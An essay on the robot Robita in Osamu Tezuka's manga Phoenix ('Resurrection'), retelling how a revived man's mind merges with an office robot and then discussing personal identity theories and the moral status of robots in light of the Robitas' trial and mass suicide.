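# Robita in Tezuka's Phoenix: a human mind in a robot body and the robots' mass suicide

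## The story of Leona and Robita

Robita is a robot in *Phoenix* (*Hi no tori*), the manga series that Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989) considered his life's work and left unfinished at his death. He began it in 1954, and it grew to twelve parts, each a separate story set in its own era. The first takes place at the dawn of Japanese history and the second near the end of the human race. The later parts alternate between past and future, moving closer to the present. *Tezuka Osamu's Circle of Life* (Godart, 2013) explains that the stories are connected by the phoenix and by rebirth. The phoenix is a bird whose blood gives eternal life to anyone who drinks it, so people in every age hunt it and ruin themselves and others in the attempt. Rebirth, a Buddhist-influenced idea, means that life passes from one being to another after death, which links characters who live thousands of years apart. Godart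 interprets the phoenix as life itself, one and eternal, and in his reading the hunters are killing for something they already share in through rebirth.

"Resurrection" (*Fukkatsu-hen*), the sixth part of *Phoenix*, tells how a dying man and an office robot become a single machine, Robita, and how nearly all the copies of that machine destroy themselves more than five centuries later. Tezuka serialized it from October 1970 to September 1971 in *COM*, a magazine he had founded for experimental work, according to EBSCO's *Phoenix (manga)*. VIZ released the 328-page English edition in December 2004, but Penguin Random House's *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix Deluxe Hardcover Collection 1* describes the whole VIZ translation as long out of print. A new edition, which follows the Japanese order of publication, begins in March 2027, but the volumes listed in Penguin Random House's *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix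 Series* stop at "Karma", the part just before "Resurrection".

### Leona, 2482 to 2484

In 2482 a young man named Leona falls from his flying car and dies. *Phoenix Volume 5*, by the comics critic Derik Badman, recounts what follows in detail. Leona floats in a nothingness that seems to be part of the afterlife, moves toward a bright light, and wakes up. A surgeon, Dr. Nielsen, has revived him with an almost completely artificial brain, the first time anyone has come back from the dead this way.

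The new brain does not work properly. At first Leona sees only lines, like television static. Then he meets the doctor, his mother and others, who look like talking sandstone and feel like stone too. The doctor operates again, which in effect means killing and reviving him a second time, and what Leona sees afterwards is more distressing. All living things now look to him like inorganic matter, some of it spiky, like coral.

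Tezuka makes the reader see people as Leona does. For roughly the first fifty pages, he draws every human except Leona the way Leona perceives them, apart from a brief scene in which two characters discuss the case without him. After that, the people gradually change from abstract shapes to rocky figures and finally to ordinary humans with gray shading. Badman understandably considers this the most interesting thing in the book. Fifty pages of these drawings make Leona's mistake about Chihiro feel like a reasonable response to what he sees, whereas a caption saying that he sees people as rocks would leave the reader merely pitying a man with a brain injury.

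Chihiro is the only figure who looks human to Leona. She is a mass-produced clerical robot, whose number Maria Antònia Martí Escayol (2012) gives as 61298 in *Lo natural y lo humano en la obra de Osamu Tezuka*. Where everyone else sees cold, expressionless metal, Leona sees a young woman in a head covering with long "ears", which are really her antennae. He falls in love with her. The page for this part of *Phoenix* on Tezuka's official website singles out a scene in which the two seem to be on a date beside a creek but are actually sitting next to a smelting furnace.

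Chihiro comes to love Leona back, but while his damaged brain explains his love for her, the story barely explains hers for him. Badman complains that Tezuka never really addresses it, and the official page gives no reason why Chihiro, who should have no emotions, starts to develop them. Instead of a cause, Tezuka offers a picture. On one page Chihiro appears at work as the rest of the world sees her, with Leona's face, made of densely overlapping letter A's, floating above her head. Badman loves the page but would have preferred binary. The missing explanation matters later because half of Robita comes from Chihiro.

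Martí Escayol focuses more on the couple's appeal to the sky, the forest, the water and the air to be glad for them, because no human can understand their love. She compares them with other couples of different species in Tezuka's work, and traces this theme to the marriages between humans and other creatures in Japanese folklore. She interprets the scene as a recognition that the natural and the artificial are not really separate. Tezuka may well have meant this, but a furnace can look like a creek to Leona, so some of the nature he is calling on may be a factory.

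Meanwhile Leona has worked out that his fall was murder, and he investigates his own death. The investigation leads him to the United States and to a part of his life he had forgotten, when he hunted the phoenix. Unlike most of its hunters, he succeeded. He killed the bird and took some of its blood before it rose again from its ashes, but he lost his nerve about drinking the blood and buried it. His relatives wanted the blood. They did not know whether he had already drunk some and become immortal, so they killed him, then arranged the revival at the start of the book so that he would lead them to the hiding place.

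Leona finds the phoenix again, and it warns him not to drink its blood. Badman points out that this is odd compared with the other parts of the series. In "Future" the phoenix has a man drink the blood so that he will outlive the destruction of the world. In "Space" it tricks a man into drinking, and his punishment is to age and grow young again forever. The blood seems to be sometimes a gift and sometimes a punishment. The phoenix tells Leona that killing himself would also be useless, because society will not let the first man revived in this way stay dead. Doctors would bring him back, and he might be more damaged than the last time.

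Unlike the usual characters in *Phoenix*, who want more life, Leona cannot escape his. When his family arrives for the blood, he burns it in front of them. He responds to their disbelief by asking what comes after immortality: "What reason is there to live?" He then asks how he should live the life he has but, as Badman notices, never answers. In the next scene, he begs the doctor who revived him either to let him die or to make him entirely a robot, because he cannot stand being part human and part machine.

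The corporation that owns Chihiro will not let Leona buy her, so the two run away to marry. They fall in with a gang of smugglers. Badman regards this episode as a detour, but it introduces the gang's half-mad physician, Doc Weekday. As Leona dies, Weekday responds to his last words by combining the couple's minds in one robot body, creating Robita.

Weekday creates Robita by joining Leona's mind with that of Chihiro, a robot, rather than by moving Leona's mind into an empty machine. Any account of who Robita is therefore has to include Chihiro. Short retellings often say instead that Leona moves into a robot or becomes one. Badman's review describes the merging correctly, but toward the end it has Leona struggling "as a robot" to keep his humanity.

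### The Robitas

The first Robita's memories of having been Leona and Chihiro fade. A family takes it in, and eventually copies of it go on sale and keep selling for centuries. Tezuka draws the model as clumsy, much like the robot in the American television series *Lost in Space*. By the last chapters of its history it is badly out of date, but people keep it anyway, and children especially love it, because it has something human that other robots lack.

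Then a boy dies in a radiation field. His parents blame the Robitas, the case goes to trial, and the court orders the destruction of a group of them. Badman says outright that the Robitas are wrongly blamed. The plot summary makes it look easier than it is to decide whether such a sentence could be just, and what kind of thing a court is sentencing when it condemns a group of robots.

The court condemns only a group of Robitas, but in 3030, after the sentence, the others destroy themselves together and the whole line dies. Most of the robots who die in the mass suicide had not been sentenced. Neither Badman nor the official page gives their number.

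The one remaining unit works for a human owner on the Moon and cannot join the others. While trying to show that it has some humanity beyond its programming, it causes its owner's death and is left alone.

### How Tezuka tells it

Tezuka tells these events out of order in "Resurrection", using dated chapters. Leona's chapters run forward from 2482 to 2484, while the Robita chapters placed between them run backward from 3030 to 3009 to 2917. The reader therefore sees the mass suicide early, before learning the reason for it. Tezuka shows it several times, and each time the reader knows a little more about what led to it.

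For a long time, the two plots seem unconnected. One is a murder mystery with a love story inside it, and the other is a puzzle about some old household robots. The first moves forward in time and the second backward, but even at their closest, between 2484 and 2917, they are more than four hundred years apart. Only the merging connects them, showing that the robots marching to their deaths in 3030 originated in a man and the illusion of a woman.

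The shuffled order has a drawback. Badman finds that the narrative rambles in places, and he does not count this among his favorite parts of the series. But if the book were told in chronological order, readers would already know what the Robitas were made from when they reached the trial. Instead, they first know about as much as the Robitas' owners do, that this is an obsolete model children like. The claim that there is something human in the Robitas looks at first like a robot's delusion or a sales pitch, but it turns out to be true.

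A plot like this is easy to summarize badly, and short accounts disagree on several details. The official page and Badman both date Leona's death to 2482, while EBSCO gives 2483. EBSCO describes Chihiro as an industrial robot, but the official page has her doing clerical work, which fits the scene where she daydreams on the job. The official page says the gang smuggles "space immigrants", while other summaries say it trades in human organs. Some critics, including Badman, call the hero Leon. Summaries also tend to omit the murder and say only that Leona dies in a car accident, which leaves out the reason anyone wanted him brought back to life. VIZ's description sets the story in 3344, which is true only of its last scene. These differences don't change the outline of the plot, but the official page is the safer guide where sources conflict on Leona's dates and Chihiro's job.

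That last scene takes place on the Moon, more than three hundred years after the suicide. Professor Saruta, a scientist with an enormous scarred nose, lands in a rocket and finds the remaining Robita, which decides to stay with him. Saruta laughs at his luck, because the women of Earth treat him as a monster, but out here "a robot falls in love with me."

Readers who had followed the series in *COM* already knew Saruta and Robita from "Future", the second part, which ran from December 1967 to September 1968, according to the official *Phoenix* page on the story. It is set in 3404, when humanity lives in underground cities and is about to destroy itself in a last war. Saruta lives in a dome on the dead surface, where he tries to bring back extinct animals with Robita as his assistant. "Resurrection" is therefore Robita's origin story, written two years after the character first appeared. English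 readers could meet the two in the same order, since VIZ began its translation with "Future" in 2002.

This changes how the suicide reads, because a reader who remembers "Future" knows from the first pages of the 3030 chapter that at least one Robita must survive to work in Saruta's dome nearly four centuries later. The suspense lies in how it got there and what it had been before. Saruta also has a kind of ancestor, the general Sarutahiko, in "Dawn", the first part. The official page on "Future" treats this recurring figure as a symbol of reincarnation, born again in one age after another. The official page on "Resurrection" extends the idea to Robita, saying that in this story even robots belong to the world in which the dead return as different beings.

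## Is Robita still Leona?

The robot that Saruta meets on the Moon in 3344 descends from Leona, a man who fell out of a flying car 862 years earlier. Whether it is still Leona depends partly on what "still" means. *The unimportance of identity*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, uses billiard balls to distinguish two kinds of identity. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, and still be two balls. A white ball that is painted red no longer looks the same, but it is numerically identical to the earlier ball because it is the same object. Robita clearly doesn't look or live like Leona, but it is less clear whether Leona has changed enormously, like the painted ball, or has ceased to exist and left something else in his place.

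Dr. Nielsen replaces most of Leona's brain, Doc Weekday fuses Leona's mind with Chihiro's, and manufacturers later copy the result into many units. A theory of identity may imply that Leona survives one of these changes but not the next. The philosophers who developed these theories did not write about Robita, so any verdict on it has to be inferred from their views.

### A mostly artificial brain

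*Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of a psychological view. This view goes back to John Locke, who defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. His successors hold, roughly, that you are whichever future being inherits your mind through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character in which each link causes the next.

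By that standard, Leona comes through Nielsen's operation fairly well. He sees his mother as sandstone, but he still thinks of her as his mother and is horrified. He has forgotten one part of his past, the phoenix hunt, but later uncovers it. The doubt is about how his mind got into the new brain. Nielsen may have copied the contents of the old brain onto an artificial one, and psychological theorists disagree about whether a person can survive that way. Sydney Shoemaker thinks so and Peter Unger does not.

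Eric Olson, the best-known defender of the biological view, holds that human people are organisms and persist through the continuation of their biological processes. On this view the brain is one more organ, so Leona with a new brain is still Leona, whatever has happened to his memories, just as a man with a new liver is the same man. But Leona died, and if the organism's life stopped completely, a biological theorist has to decide whether Nielsen restarted that organism or only made its remains function again.

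The biological view may seem perverse, since most people feel that they would go wherever their memories went. The main argument for it is that a healthy human organism seems to think. If Leona is something other than the organism sitting in his chair, then two things are thinking his thoughts, and he cannot know which of them he is. *Personal identity* (Schechtman, 2017) reports the reply that biological accounts have many of the same problems. Some philosophers also propose that an organism constitutes a person without being identical to one, much as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. This unresolved dispute hardly matters for the man Nielsen revives, because both camps can accept that he is Leona.

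### Two minds in one body

Weekday's operation is harder, because two minds go in and one comes out. If Leona survives as Robita, Chihiro seems to have as good a claim, and the two claims together lead to trouble:

1. Leona is Robita.
2. Chihiro is Robita.
3. If two things are each identical with a third, they are identical with each other.
4. So Leona is Chihiro.

The conclusion is false, because Leona was a murdered man and Chihiro was an office robot he fell in love with. Line 3 just states how identity works, so at least one of the first two lines must be wrong, unless the conclusion is true after all.

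The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in *Causation and memory theories of personal identity* (2018), lists four options for what happens when persons merge. In "End", both original people perish and a new one begins, so lines 1 and 2 are false. In "Singleton", one of the two survives, though nobody knows which, so only one of those lines is false. The other two options keep both lines and accept the conclusion that there was only ever one person, either wholly present in two places or half in each. Leona and the partner he eloped with would then be the same person.

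Pruss objects that Singleton requires some fact about who is who beyond the facts about memory, brain and body. Some philosophers accept such facts. Trenton Merricks, for example, holds that psychological and physical continuity are evidence that someone has persisted but do not always guarantee it. People who believe in souls can accept them too, since Leona's soul could enter Robita whether or not Chihiro had a soul. Tezuka shows Leona floating in an afterlife, so a soul would fit the story, but it would not help anyone find out whether Robita had Leona's.

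Psychological theorists more often choose End. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, gives a condition that explains why. X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no other person living at the same time as either one is continuous with the other. Robita is continuous with both Leona and Chihiro, who lived at the same time, so neither of them meets the condition for being the same person as Robita.

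This works only if Chihiro is a person. If she was an office machine with no mind, Leona has no rival and Parfit's condition makes him Robita. If her feelings were real and she could think of herself as herself, as Locke required, Leona has a rival and cannot claim to be Robita on this ground. Tezuka refuses to explain how Chihiro came to love Leona, so he leaves open whether Leona survived.

David Lewis gave psychological theorists a way to say that both lovers survive. He treated a person as a series of stages spread out in time, much as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can merge and share the same tarmac from there on. Likewise, Leona and Chihiro would be two people who share every stage after the operation. Uzquiano's *Survival and Identity* explains that people are identical *at a time* if they share their stage at that time, which is a weaker relation than being identical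 outright. If "is" means identity at a time, lines 1 and 2 are true of the years after the operation. The conclusion is also true of those years, but this isn't a problem because Leona and Chihiro were not identical at any time before the operation. The drawback is that two people live in Robita's body and neither can tell.

On Olson's view, the argument fails at line 1. Leona is an organism and no organism becomes Robita, so Leona dies when his body does. Robita could still be a person, because the biological view is only about what human people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view is consistent with there being other people who are not organisms, such as intelligent robots. Robita could even be Chihiro, since a theory of human organisms does not settle what it takes for a robot to persist.

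Parfit thought it was a mistake to demand a yes or no answer. He imagined two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up remembers both lives. This person keeps any compatible traits, so someone who plans to visit Venice and someone who plans to visit Padua become one person with both plans. Opposed traits weaken or cancel out, so a Labour voter fused with a Conservative becomes a floating voter. Parfit admitted that some people would regard this as death. He replied that only the very self-satisfied would regard changes to their character and desires as death, and that someone about to fuse has as much control over the resulting person's actions as someone about to marry has over the couple's. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive.

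The comparison with marriage suits a couple who ran away to marry, but Parfit's partners choose each other carefully, perhaps after a "trial fusion", and make sure they are compatible. Leona, by contrast, is dying, and the official *Phoenix* page describes Weekday acting on his last words but mentions no wish of Chihiro's. It is unclear how much of a young man's character would survive being mixed with a clerical robot's.

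Leona had earlier begged Nielsen either to let him die or to make him entirely a robot. The theories disagree about which of these Weekday's operation does. On Olson's view Leona dies, on Lewis's he lives on as a robot, and on Parfit's the outcome is something in between.

### The memories fade

The first Robita gradually forgets having been Leona and Chihiro. Leaving aside the problem of fusion, this forgetting is a good test of the memory criterion, the simplest psychological view of personal identity. On this view, a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience that person had. Philosophers often attribute it to Locke, though it is uncertain whether he held it.

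The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made famous the classic objection to the memory criterion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student pays a library fine. She remembers paying it when she is a middle-aged lawyer, but as an old woman she remembers her law career and nothing of her youth. By the memory criterion, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible, because if the first two claims are true, the old woman must also be the student.

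Robita fits the same pattern. Soon after the operation, it remembers being Leona. Much later, it remembers its early days as a robot but no longer remembers Leona. Under the memory criterion, the later Robita is the same person as the early one, and the early one is the same person as Leona, but the later one is not Leona.

Defenders of the criterion reply that indirect memory is enough. The old woman is the student because she remembers a time when she could remember the student's life. A similar chain would connect a forgetful Robita to Leona if the memories faded gradually enough for each period to overlap with the next. But a chain made only of memories breaks whenever someone sleeps without dreaming, and presumably whenever someone switches Robita off. This is one reason later theorists also count beliefs and other mental states, since a belief held at night can persist through sleep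 and cause the same belief in the morning.

Reid also objected that memory presupposes identity. He took his memory of a deed as evidence that "it was done by me who now remember it". Robita is a counterexample. Leona remembers an outing to a creek, and Chihiro, whose brain was not damaged, presumably remembers the same outing as taking place beside a smelting furnace. A newly awakened Robita would have both memories from the inside, but it could not sensibly conclude that it had been sitting next to itself.

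Parfit, following Shoemaker, used the concept of quasi-memory, or "q-memory", for this. Someone q-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody really had it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the way ordinary memories do. The person who had the experience can be someone else. People with q-memories of other lives would learn to think "someone, probably I, did that", and might have to work out who it was.

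The chain reply fixes the logical problem, but it requires very little connection to Leona. Parfit therefore distinguished continuity from connectedness. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees and fades. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links, however long, so a Robita in 3030 could be fully continuous with Leona without having any direct connection to him. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more. He suggested calling someone at the far end of such a chain an "ancestral self", about as close to us as a great-great-grandparent. That seems about right for Leona after 546 years.

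### One Robita becomes many

Copying creates a different problem that would arise even if Chihiro had never existed and nobody had forgotten anything. Let A be a unit that dies in the mass suicide of 3030, and B the unit that Saruta finds on the Moon.

1. Leona is A.
2. Leona is B.
3. So A is B.

But A has been gone for three centuries when B meets Saruta, and one thing cannot both have perished and still be there.

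The usual psychological answer rejects both premises. It holds that continuity amounts to identity only when it does not branch, so once there are two equally good candidates, neither is Leona. Oddly, if copying a mind preserves psychological continuity, this means the first Robita ceases to exist when the factory switches on the second, even though nobody has touched the first. One could avoid this by ruling that copying never preserves identity, so that the first Robita survives and the others only resemble it. But Leona's mind may also have been copied into Robita, and perhaps even into his artificial brain. Anyone who rules out the factory's copies therefore has to explain why Weekday's operation would preserve Leona's identity when the factory's copying does not.

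Lewis could accept both premises in his weaker sense, where "is" means identity at a time before the copying. The conclusion is then also true of that time, which is harmless because A and B separate only afterwards. On his account, all the people who will later separate already exist and share their early stages. The number of people who fell from the flying car in 2482 would then depend on how many Robitas the manufacturers later sold, which is consistent but hard to believe. Olson avoids this difficulty by rejecting both premises, since Leona was an organism and neither A nor B is.

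Parfit agreed that it is best not to call either copy Leona but denied that this resembles death. He used a case from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons divide a man's brain between two bodies. The man would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, so "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit wrote that to treat losing one's identity by multiplying as death is to confuse nought with two. According to Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit later called what is worth keeping "Relation R", which is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and many.

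In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that he is about to die of a heart attack while his Replica, an exact copy, will live for another forty years. Most people who think the Replica is someone else would find this almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. His argument would be hard to extend to unit A facing destruction while unit B is safe on the Moon, because Parfit's Replica is newly made and shares nearly his whole past, while two Robitas may have spent centuries in different households.

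### What is left of Leona

The story does give signs that the Robitas inherited something from Leona. They have a human manner that children love, they know games, and they later claim to be human. Badman partly accepts this claim and concludes that even becoming a robot "does not destroy Leon's humanity".

That may be so, but humanity is not unique to Leona. A good engineer could have given a robot a warm manner, and a child can have her father's laugh without being her father. Some of the warmth may also have come from Chihiro, who had begun to feel things before Weekday touched her. Q-remembering the fall from the car, or burning the phoenix's blood, would be much better evidence of a link to Leona in particular, but those memories fade. Still, the Robitas are the way they are partly because Leona was the way he was, and this causal link is part of what psychological theorists mean by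 continuity. It supports the idea that the Robitas inherited something from him, but it does not make any of them Leona.

Whether this is bad for Leona depends on whether survival requires being the very same individual. Merricks and Ernest Sosa argue that identity matters in its own right. If they are right, and if Lewis's shared stages are as hard to believe as they seem, then Leona was probably gone by the time the second Robita left the factory, and the Robitas' resemblance to him is no consolation. Parfit argued that the psychological relation is what we have reason to want, whoever has it.

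Olson's position is closer to Parfit's than his view of Leona's death suggests. According to Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), Olson thinks that numerical identity does not settle practical matters such as self-concern. He could say that Leona had reason to care, for his own sake, about what happened to Robita, even though Leona died in 2484. Gurba disagrees, arguing that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

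Parfit's view is the more convincing one in Robita's case. He observed that once we know all the facts about a machine, nobody insists that "Is it the same machine?" must have an answer, and he thought people should learn to see themselves the same way. Leona goes from man to machine within two years, and it is hard to find a point where the question would start or stop needing an answer. On this view, a good deal of Leona may have survived in Robita in 2484, mixed with Chihiro, but by 3030 the direct connections to him had mostly or entirely gone, and Parfit thought those were the part of survival most worth having.

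## The trial: are the Robitas products or persons?

The court blamed a group of Robitas for a boy's death in a radiation field, which makes sense only if they could have known better and acted otherwise. It then ordered the whole group destroyed, much as a manufacturer might scrap a faulty product line. A judge could defend either decision alone, but together they treat the Robitas as both persons and products. Responsible agents can deserve punishment, but a court normally has to show what each defendant did. A manufacturer can scrap products without such proof because it isn't finding them guilty of anything.

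Guilt is separate from moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that harming it wrongs it and not just its owner. Tachibana (2023) illustrates this in *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点*, a Japanese talk on the moral status of robots, with two cases based on the work of the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. A friend who borrows your bicycle and smashes it has wronged you, but a friend who babysits for you and kills the child has wronged the child. A baby therefore has moral status, though it cannot be guilty of anything. A dog has some too, and a court may have a dangerous dog put down without blaming it. So the Robitas could be more than products and still not be fit to stand trial.

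One could argue that the Robitas have moral status because of what they can feel, how people respond to them, or their descent from a human being. The philosophers who base moral status on such grounds were not writing about Tezuka, so we can only infer how they would judge the trial.

### A faulty product

The case for treating the Robitas as products starts from their being copies. If one unit's design leads it to endanger a child, every unit with that design probably shares the fault, and it would be reckless to wait for a second death. For the same reason, an engineer can ground a fleet of aircraft after one crash without first finding a fault in each plane.

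That reasoning could justify a recall, but the sentence doesn't work well as one. A design fault would be present in every Robita, yet the court condemned only a group. The fault would have to be one that only this group shared, perhaps from a bad repair, and Badman mentions nothing of the kind. As a punishment, the sentence covers too many robots, unless every unit in the group took part. Being copies doesn't make them share the guilt. If someone copied a robot after it committed a crime, it would be hard to say whether both were guilty. But the boy died long after the model first went on sale, and one existing unit would be no more responsible for what another did to him than one twin is for the other's theft.

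Another argument for treating the Robitas as products is that once a court has found a machine guilty, there is less pressure to find out which humans were responsible. The boy's parents blamed the Robitas, but somebody had let a child get into a radiation field. It may have been the parents or whoever was in charge of the field.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on October 30, made a similar argument about real machines. He called them "tools, not persons" and warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he wants the humans who develop these systems to answer for what they do. The address itself calls for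 accountability in both the development and the use of AI. The difference would matter in the Robitas' case, because Doc Weekday had presumably been dead for centuries, while the parents and the Robitas' users were still around.

The Pope also gives a reason for calling machines tools. Quoting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he says that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or work means. Robita doesn't fit this description well, because it has a body and comes partly from a man who had fallen in love and eloped. The Pope's reason could therefore hold for today's systems but not for Robita.

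His worry about blame doesn't depend on that description. It applies well to the trial, but it counts against the court more than against the Robitas. The court obscured human responsibility by finding machines guilty, apparently without giving them any rights. If the Robitas had had a right to a defense, they might have shown that they were innocent.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds a version of the product view that would apply even if the Robitas were proven to feel. In 2010 she argued that robots should be slaves. As Tachibana summarizes her position, robots should not have rights even if they are capable of having them, because they would take up resources that people need and confuse the question of who is responsible. David Gunkel, a philosopher who has written a book on robot rights, accepts that these dangers are real. But he replies that people sympathize with robots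 even when they know they are machines, so forbidding people to treat robots as companions asks a lot of them. He adds that keeping a class of slaves can also damage the masters and their institutions. Bryson's advice would come centuries too late in the Robitas' world, where children already love the robots.

### What can a Robita feel?

People who base moral status on capacities would say the court skipped the main question, which is whether the Robitas can feel or have interests of their own. On this view, either is enough for moral status, whatever a being is made of. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and it is hard to see why it should matter less in metal than in flesh. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who criticizes this approach, sets out its reasoning in three steps: a certain property is enough for moral status, everything in a certain class has that property, and this individual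 belongs to the class.

Mass production helps the Robitas' case at the second step, because if one Robita can feel pain, others with the same design very likely can too. The engineer makes the same inference about the aircraft, so anyone who condemns the units together because they are alike has to accept that evidence of feeling in one is evidence of feeling in all. One unit's guilt does not make the others guilty, because guilt depends on what a unit did and not on how it works.

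Gunkel has three objections to the capacity view. First, nobody has an agreed definition of consciousness or pain. Second, even with a definition, nobody would know how to check whether a robot had either. Third, it would be wrong to build a robot that can suffer just so that it could qualify for rights. The third objection is a complaint against Weekday and the manufacturers, and it doesn't weaken the claim to rights of the Robitas they have already made. The first two are serious, but they apply to animals as well, and courts punish cruelty to dogs without a theory of consciousness. Evidence of consciousness or pain in a Robita would still count even if it were hard to assess, and nothing in Badman's account suggests that this court looked for any.

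Proof that the Robitas could feel would not have acquitted them, but the court would then have needed a good reason to destroy them, as it would with a dog. It would have needed a much better reason if they also understood what was about to happen to them.

### What people believe about robot minds

People may not be very good at judging such evidence. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments, most of them on how people react to robots that seem exactly like humans. In one, 301 people rated a pharmacy employee. Some saw a photograph of a woman, some saw the same photograph with a caption calling her an advanced robot, and the rest saw a real robot called Erica. On a scale from 0 to 10 for seeming to have consciousness and a soul, the woman scored 8.60, the supposed robot with the same face 1.68, and Erica 0.90. In another experiment, with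 201 people, those who saw the employee as less of a living organism also thought she had less consciousness, soul and empathy.

De Freitas and colleagues call this speciesism, a bias in favor of one's own species, and conclude that people do not judge such robots rationally. These two experiments don't quite establish that the judgments are irrational. A robot that looks, talks and works like a human may or may not be conscious, so some participants may have been cautious.

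Another experiment tried to change people's beliefs about robot minds directly. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to watch a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds like ours or that they could not. The participants wrote down why the argument was probably true, which was meant to make them absorb it, and then answered questions about a picture of Erica.

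| Measure (0–10 unless marked) | "No mind" video | "Mind" video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a store with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Feeling that robots blur the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |
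| Share choosing the pro-robot charity | 40% | 50% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for the charity. They appeared even though participants found the "no mind" video more convincing. So a short argument can shift people's opinions about robot minds, at least for a while, and people are more comfortable with a robot when they think robots could have minds.

But the researchers didn't ask whether harming a robot would wrong it. Someone can be happy to have a robot bring the soup without caring what happens to it afterwards. The closest participants came to a moral choice was donating one dollar, either to a society against cruelty to robots or to an organization that the researchers described as trying to prevent human-like robots, and the difference between the groups' donations could be due to chance. Some participants had just written in favor of one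 side and may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Both groups saw the same robot, Erica, so the videos changed only what people believed about her.

The last experiment closely resembles Tezuka's plot. The researchers asked people to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and analyzed answers from 519 participants. One group read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, where radiation damage killed them early. A second group read that the robots eventually wore out, and a third read nothing about death. The mining group rated the robots' ability to understand harm to themselves at 40 out of 100, compared with 49 in the second group and 47 in the third. The difference in moral concern for the robots was larger, with a rating of 35 in the mining group compared with 49 and 51 in the other two.

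De Freitas and colleagues explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. People who want a robot to do deadly work would rather believe that it doesn't understand, much as people think kangaroos suffer less when they are labeled as food animals. This is plausible, though participants may also have assumed that nobody would design a mining robot to understand its own death. In the researchers' analysis, the lower ratings for understanding account for only 4 or 5 points of the 14- to 16-point drop in concern.

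If people in 3030 are like these participants, a court trying an obsolete robot over a child's death would find it convenient to think the robot mindless. The experiments cannot show that the court would be wrong. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that, if claims of robot consciousness become hard to disprove, denying robots rights might inevitably stem from speciesism. That doesn't follow. A claim can be hard to disprove simply because nobody knows how to test it, and people can doubt it for that reason without being prejudiced.

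### Meeting a Robita

Gunkel prefers not to wait for proof about minds before deciding moral status. He takes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas the idea that ethics comes before knowledge of what things are, so we find ourselves obliged to respond to someone and only afterwards work out who or what it was. On this view, moral status arises in the relation. The question is then whether a robot can have what Levinas called a face, which roughly means that it can confront us as another being with a claim on us. The children who love the Robitas seem to treat them as such beings.

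Leona is a hard case for this view. After a surgical error alters his sight, he responds to Chihiro as a person and is horrified by his own mother. If moral status depended on how others strike us, his mother would have lost hers because of that error, at least in relation to him.

This objection is stronger against a similar view, which Tachibana attributes to Kate Darling. She argues that social robots should have legal protection because people tend to see them as human-like, whatever the robots themselves feel. Gunkel criticizes her for relying on changeable feelings and for turning the other into a mirror image of ourselves. Gunkel can say that Leona's mother has a claim on her son however she looks to him. But then he has to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that she is a person with feelings, which is the kind of fact he wanted to avoid relying on.

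Tachibana finds a similar difficulty in Levinas himself, for whom the other who makes a claim on us is hungry and has a body that can be hurt. This looks like a condition for moral status, which would bring back the capacity view. Tachibana tentatively suggests that the essential thing might be that the other can die but has not yet died, rather than its capacity to feel pain. The condemned Robitas would meet that condition.

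Tachibana's main objection concerns third parties, and a trial involves many of them. One person's care for a pet robot does not by itself give the robot a right, because a right is something other people have to respect as well. Once they are involved, somebody has to compare their claims with the robot's and decide whom to protect if one threatens another. Levinas treated this as a question of justice, distinct from the encounter between two beings, and Tachibana thinks Gunkel leaves it out. The relational view gives a judge no way to choose between a child who loves the family's Robita and parents who blame the same model for their son's death.

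### Because Leona was human

A lawyer for the Robitas might have done better to argue that they deserve the same moral status as humans because they descend from Leona, who was human. People usually grant humans moral status without asking how much they can feel or understand. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people showed more moral concern for humans with severe mental disabilities than for more intelligent monkeys. Ancestry might also be easier to prove than consciousness, if the manufacturers kept records.

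This view gives no weight to Chihiro, who is as much a part of Robita as Leona is. It implies that if Weekday had put only her mind into the new body, with all her love for Leona, a court could have scrapped the result without wronging anyone. The official *Phoenix* page calls Robita "a robot with feelings", and those feelings could have come from either of them. A Robita's distress would hurt just as much whether it came from Leona or Chihiro, so it would be strange if it mattered only when it came from Leona. Even Leona is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that being human requires a living brain, because his was almost entirely artificial two years before he became a robot.

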